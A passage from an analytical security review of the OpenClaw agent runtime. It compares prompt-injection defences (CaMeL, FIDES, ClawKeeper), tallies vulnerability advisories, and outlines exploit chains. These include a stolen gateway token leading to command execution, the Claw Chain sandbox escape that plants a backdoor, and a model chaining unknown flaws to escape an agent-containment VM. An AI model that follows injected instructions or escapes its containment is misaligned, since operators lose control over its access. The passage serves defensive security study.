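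Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while reading injected attacks. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. CaMeL's figure was 67% in an earlier version. The loss of seven percentage points is modest for a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack.

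The guarantee covers only policies that somebody has written, and the extracted values can still be false. CaMeL also has difficulty when untrusted text legitimately determines the task, as when a user says "do what my manager asks in this email". The program can't include steps that are unknown until the agent opens the email.

FIDES, a 2025 design from Microsoft researchers, is more flexible because its planner keeps choosing steps as the work proceeds. It hides untrusted results from the planner by storing them in variables. If the planner has to read one, FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as influenced by that text and restricts the planner's tool calls accordingly.

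Both designs suit tools with a narrow purpose. OpenClaw's command tool is harder to track, because one command can read hundreds of files and mix their contents in its output. A cautious system would have to label that output with every restriction on every file the command could have read, and would soon block most useful actions. CaMeL's 77% is therefore weak evidence of how many OpenClaw tasks would still work under the same design. A local runtime could use narrower tools instead of a general command tool, such as one that only adds a row to a spreadsheet.

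### ClawKeeper's results

ClawKeeper, built for OpenClaw, leaves the agent's broad tools in place and adds written safety rules, a plugin that enforces fixed checks, and the separate watcher agent described earlier. Liu and colleagues tested it with the model GLM-5 on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories. Two people judged each result.

| Attack category | ClawKeeper | Best other tool tested |
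|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% |
| Leaking credentials or private data | 85% | 70% |
| Gaining extra privileges | 85% | 60% |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% |
| Changing configuration files | 90% | 65% |
| Exploiting insecure settings | 85% | 65% |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% |

ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks across all categories. With 20 attacks in a category, a score of 90% is consistent with a true rate between about 68% and 99%. The comparison with other tools is therefore more convincing for dangerous commands (a gap of 45 percentage points) than for data leaks (15 points).

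The judges counted a defence as successful only if it blocked the threat without harming legitimate functions. But the quantitative evaluation had no separate set of ordinary tasks, so there is no task-completion rate to compare with CaMeL's. A defence that interrupts too many harmless requests could still score well on a test made up of attacks.

Liu and colleagues also report that the watcher's success rate rose from about 90% to 95% as it processed 100 more attacks and updated its own rules. Those attacks came from the same seven categories, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar ones. An attacker could also try to train the watcher to treat a harmful action as normal, so a watcher that learns from hostile material needs protection from it.

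ClawKeeper is a useful addition for an operator who can't remove the agent's powerful tools. It doesn't replace removing them, because when it misses an attack, the agent still has whatever access the operator gave it.

### Does a useful assistant need broad access?

The main objection to all these measures is that a general assistant is useful because it can use several services together. To answer "have I paid this supplier, and if not, when should I?", it may need email, bank records and a calendar. An operator can't predict every such request, and an assistant that lacks access to one of the three has to return the task to the user. Users whose requests are refused often enough are likely to switch to full access and leave it on.

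The usual reply is that the operator can divide access by task. Few requests need every permission at once, and even answering the supplier question requires only reading. One agent could read the three sources and reply only to the operator, while another could make payments but never open email. OpenClaw itself advises operators to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

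This reply is convincing for regular jobs, where the operator can set up the division once and keep using it. It is weaker for requests that involve reading private data, consulting outside material and then sending something to another person. Dividing such a request among several agents doesn't remove the risk if they pass free text to one another, since that text can contain the hostile instruction. For these requests, the operator can give the agent temporary access and check the final message or payment before it goes out. This takes some attention, but only for the few tasks that need the dangerous combination.

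## What published vulnerabilities and audits show

An operator who gives an agent broad access depends on the runtime's checks, and published vulnerabilities are the largest record of how those checks have failed. Suwansathit and colleagues assigned each of their 470 advisories to an attack surface, the part of the system where an attacker could use the flaw. They then mapped the surfaces to six stages of an attack. Five of the stages, including initial access and privilege escalation, come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. The sixth, context manipulation, covers text that changes what the model does before any unwanted command runs.

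The study has two sets of figures, one from February 2026 and one that runs to 15 April.

| Attack surface | February set | April set | Share of April set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Exec policy | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| File, process and browser tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
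| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider, links between agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The gateway and the messaging channels together account for just over half of the April set. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high.

The paper's detailed explanations mostly cover the February advisories, so they don't explain the April totals. Of the 35 channel advisories in February, 13 were the allowlist flaws and 10 were the webhook flaws described earlier, while 12 concerned leaked credentials or injected content. This breakdown excludes the 84 channel advisories added by April.

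Of the 40 tool advisories in February, 30 concerned files and processes and 10 concerned the browser. In eight of the 30, a file path could escape its permitted folder, and in seven, a tool could contact network addresses it should have refused. Six of the ten browser flaws were rated high severity. Suwansathit and colleagues consider unauthenticated access to the agent's browser equivalent to control of the agent.

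### Why the counts measure attention as well as risk

Reports about the exec policy rose from 46 to 77 between the two sets, but it fell from first place to third because reports about the gateway and the channels grew faster. Those parts may have had more flaws left to find, or researchers may have turned to them after so much scrutiny of the exec policy.

The pace of reporting also changed too quickly for the code alone to explain. Advisories arrived at about four a day until 16 February, 12 or 13 a day for the rest of that month, and five a day from March to mid-April. One company can noticeably affect the count, as AISLE, a security company, reports that its automated system found the vulnerabilities in 15 of the first 73 advisories within a couple of weeks.

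Few projects attract as much scrutiny as OpenClaw. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports that it had about 388,000 stars by 26 August. A rival runtime with 20 advisories may be safer than OpenClaw, or it may just have had fewer people looking for vulnerabilities.

Advisory counts also exclude attacks that don't require a software flaw. Skills and plugins account for only 6.0% of the April set, but a skill that lists a false prerequisite can do harm even when OpenClaw works as designed.

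The causes of the vulnerabilities are more informative than their number. The 13 allowlist flaws all came from the same mistake, which is stronger evidence of a design problem than 13 unrelated bugs would be.

### From a tool call to the host

A severity rating normally describes one flaw at a time, but an attacker can combine several. The attack with a stolen gateway token, described earlier, is the study's main example. It joined three weaknesses:

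1. OpenClaw's code for outgoing messages accepted any gateway address its caller supplied. This made it possible to direct a connection to an attacker's server.
2. One of the agent's tools accepted such an address from the model, which exposed the gateway's token.
3. The route for node commands accepted changes to a node's list of approved programs, so the stolen token was enough to run any program there.

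Suwansathit and colleagues call this attack unauthenticated because the attacker starts without a credential. The attacker still had to influence the model and then reach the real gateway, and the loopback default normally blocks connections from other machines.

Checking the address before connecting would have broken the chain, because the token would never have reached the attacker.

The paper uses this chain to argue for a single policy that covers every layer. The example only partly supports that argument, because one local check would have stopped the chain. But an attacker could also have stolen a token through the control page's link flaw, CVE-2026-25253, and continued from the third step, so fixing one entry point doesn't protect the later steps.

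The chain mattered most to operators with an allowlist. If the exec policy is `full` and `off`, a manipulated model can request the harmful command directly, and the attacker doesn't need a token.

In February, the security company Endor Labs reported a similar flaw in OpenClaw's gateway tool, rated 7.6 out of 10 for severity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, the company concluded that developers should validate model output and tool parameters at every layer, as they would user input.

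### Claw Chain

Cyera's Claw Chain starts with an attacker who can already run code inside the OpenShell sandbox. According to The Hacker News, four flaws could then give the attacker lasting control of the machine.

| Flaw | What it contributed | Check that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44113 | Reading files outside the sandbox | Reading the same file that the sandbox had checked |
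| CVE-2026-44115 | Running unapproved commands to expose more secrets | Interpreting embedded text as the shell would |
| CVE-2026-44118 | Owner-level control of the configuration, scheduled jobs and command execution | Taking owner status from the authenticated session |
| CVE-2026-44112 | Writing outside the sandbox to plant a backdoor | Writing to the same file that the sandbox had checked |

The attacker combines the first two flaws to collect credentials and other sensitive files. The third lets the attacker go from accessing data to controlling the runtime, and the fourth lets them keep that control.

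Checking owner status would have stopped an attacker from moving from the second flaw to the third. OpenClaw now issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners and uses a caller's token to determine their status. However, the write flaw apparently didn't require owner-level control. An attacker stopped at the third step might still have read credentials and planted a backdoor. Version 2026.4.22 fixed all four flaws, which was safer than fixing only one.

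Cyera says each step looks like normal agent behaviour to traditional security controls. This is plausible for reading files and running commands, which agents do routinely, but less so for the two file races if the attacker has to swap a path repeatedly until the timing works.

AI systems can now find such combinations themselves. Trail of Bits, an American security company, asked the model GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine used to contain agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. Vendors therefore have less reason to leave a minor flaw unfixed on the grounds that an attacker would need two others to exploit it.

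### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced that Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit of its code through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the maintainers' recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities across 27 private advisories. None was critical, two were high severity, 16 were medium and six were low.

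The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help search for flaws, and people at Trail of Bits then reviewed the results. In this programme, one engineer usually spends a week on a project's code, sorting real flaws from false alarms and writing fixes. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, each engagement starts with a consultation with the maintainers, and engineers review findings before sending them on.

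ClawBeat lists several recurring causes. The examples here are hypothetical:

- **Lost permissions.** A request passed through several steps, and a restriction didn't follow it. For example, a guest's session might require a sandbox while a child session that it starts does not.
- **Several names for one thing.** Two parts of the program used different internal names for the same entity. A rule that blocks an account under one name might then miss it under another.
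- **A check on one object and an action on another.** The runtime might approve one file and then open a different one.
- **Permission checks made too early.** A long-running task might continue to use access that the operator had since revoked.

These causes resemble flaws that OpenClaw had repaired months earlier, including the ones in OpenShell. The maintainers had fixed individual cases, but auditors could still find the same pattern elsewhere in the code.

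According to ClawBeat, versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (a long-term support release) fix all "actionable" issues, though the maintainers may have decided that some findings were not actionable. Even so, this compares well with the programme as a whole. Trail of Bits counted 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases, and projects had accepted patches for 472 (23%). Many of those projects may have had less time or fewer maintainers.

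The absence of critical findings is encouraging, but one audit can't rule out critical flaws. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* notes that attackers later exploited two financial projects that Trail of Bits had audited.

The audit was also less independent than one by a company with no connection to the project. OpenAI runs the programme and supports OpenClaw, and Steinberger leads a team inside OpenAI. Protos also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits. These connections are a reason for caution about what the audit did not find. They don't make the 24 findings doubtful, since an auditor trying to please its client would have little reason to invent flaws.

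### What counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers reject more reports than they publish. OpenClaw says people filed 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, and that by the end of that period the maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the 470 advisories they studied as filed, but the smaller total suggests that most of them were published ones.

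The maintainers say that the most alarming reports are the least reliable. Their figures support this, although the second row of the table comes from subtracting the critical reports from the totals.

| Reports | Number | Published | Closed as invalid | Share closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |

Relabelling may explain part of this gap. If the maintainers accept a report but lower its severity, it leaves the critical group, which makes the remaining critical reports look worse.

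The maintainers say they reject reports such as "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things", which describe authority that the operator has deliberately granted. They received about 12 reports a day on average and couldn't investigate each one as an emergency. They wrote down their trust model partly so that they could point to it when closing a report.

Other projects have the same problem. The maintainers mention that the data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty programme in January after a flood of technical-sounding reports that described nothing exploitable. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how overstretched maintainers must separate real flaws from plausible but false ones produced with AI. A maintainer in the Patch the Planet programme told Trail of Bits that other AI-generated reports are usually right about a bug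 but almost always misunderstand the project's security model.

The maintainers' rule excluding prompt injection that crosses no documented boundary is more controversial. Two flaws in the study by Suwansathit and colleagues show where that boundary can lie:

- OpenClaw once added information about a Slack channel to the system prompt, so text from outside could appear among the runtime's own instructions.
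- OpenClaw also stored messages from one agent to another as if a user had typed them. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore give apparent user instructions to another. The repair records where each message came from and labels messages from other sessions for the model.

In both cases, OpenClaw gave text more authority than its source had, and the maintainers could correct that.

The critics argue that prompt injection can do harm even when the code has no errors. MITRE lists instructions injected through search results, messages and third-party skills as a way for attackers to gain initial access to OpenClaw. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that prompt injection, malicious extensions and weak deployment settings interact, so developers should treat them as connected engineering risks. On this view, the maintainers can't dismiss an injection as expected behaviour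 if their design gives the injected text access to a shell.

A working policy that denies a tool still denies it when a manipulated model requests it. The danger is that the model could misuse what the policy permits. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a manipulated model may invoke a tool that policy would otherwise have denied.

The maintainers' rule excludes most prompt injection, which reduces the number of advisories about it. The 11 advisories about text the model reads (2.3% of the April set) therefore don't show that prompt injection is rare or harmless.

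The maintainers also wrote the trust model they use to judge reports, so outsiders have to rely on their decisions about the 746 closed reports. An independent review of a random sample of those reports would provide better evidence than the examples either side chooses.

Some criticism concerns choices that may never lead to an advisory. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, says that version 2.0 doesn't encrypt stored secrets on disk. Encryption would help if someone copied the disk or a backup, but much less against a malicious command running under the gateway's account, because the gateway must be able to decrypt the secrets.

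### Agents of Chaos

The same dispute affects how people read *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study. By the maintainers' account, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found "ugly failures". The maintainers say the researchers gave the agents broad shell access in "sudo mode", disabled their guardrails and used no sandbox. They object that the paper presented the results as what users get from a normal installation. They add that the paper now briefly acknowledges that the guardrails were off.

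Part of this objection is strong, because OpenClaw's trust model at the time assumed one trusted person for each agent, and the 20 people trying to attack shared agents in *Agents of Chaos* were far outside it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that how severe the risks are depends on whether one person or several use the system. In a shared deployment, another user can be the attacker. The failures in *Agents of Chaos* are therefore better evidence about sharing a powerful agent with potentially hostile people than about using a private assistant.

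The maintainers' objection to the experiment's settings is weaker. The sandbox is optional, so running without one was normal. The default exec policy was apparently stricter in February, but version 2026.4.2 loosened it. By the time the maintainers published their objection, a new installation gave the agent broad shell access and no sandbox, the same settings they criticised in the experiment.

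The maintainers advise groups to use separate agents and credentials for each trust boundary and to turn on sandboxing. This is good advice for any team and would probably have limited how far the researchers could get. It has become more important since OpenClaw extended its trust model to teams, because a team no longer fits that model if someone steals one member's account.
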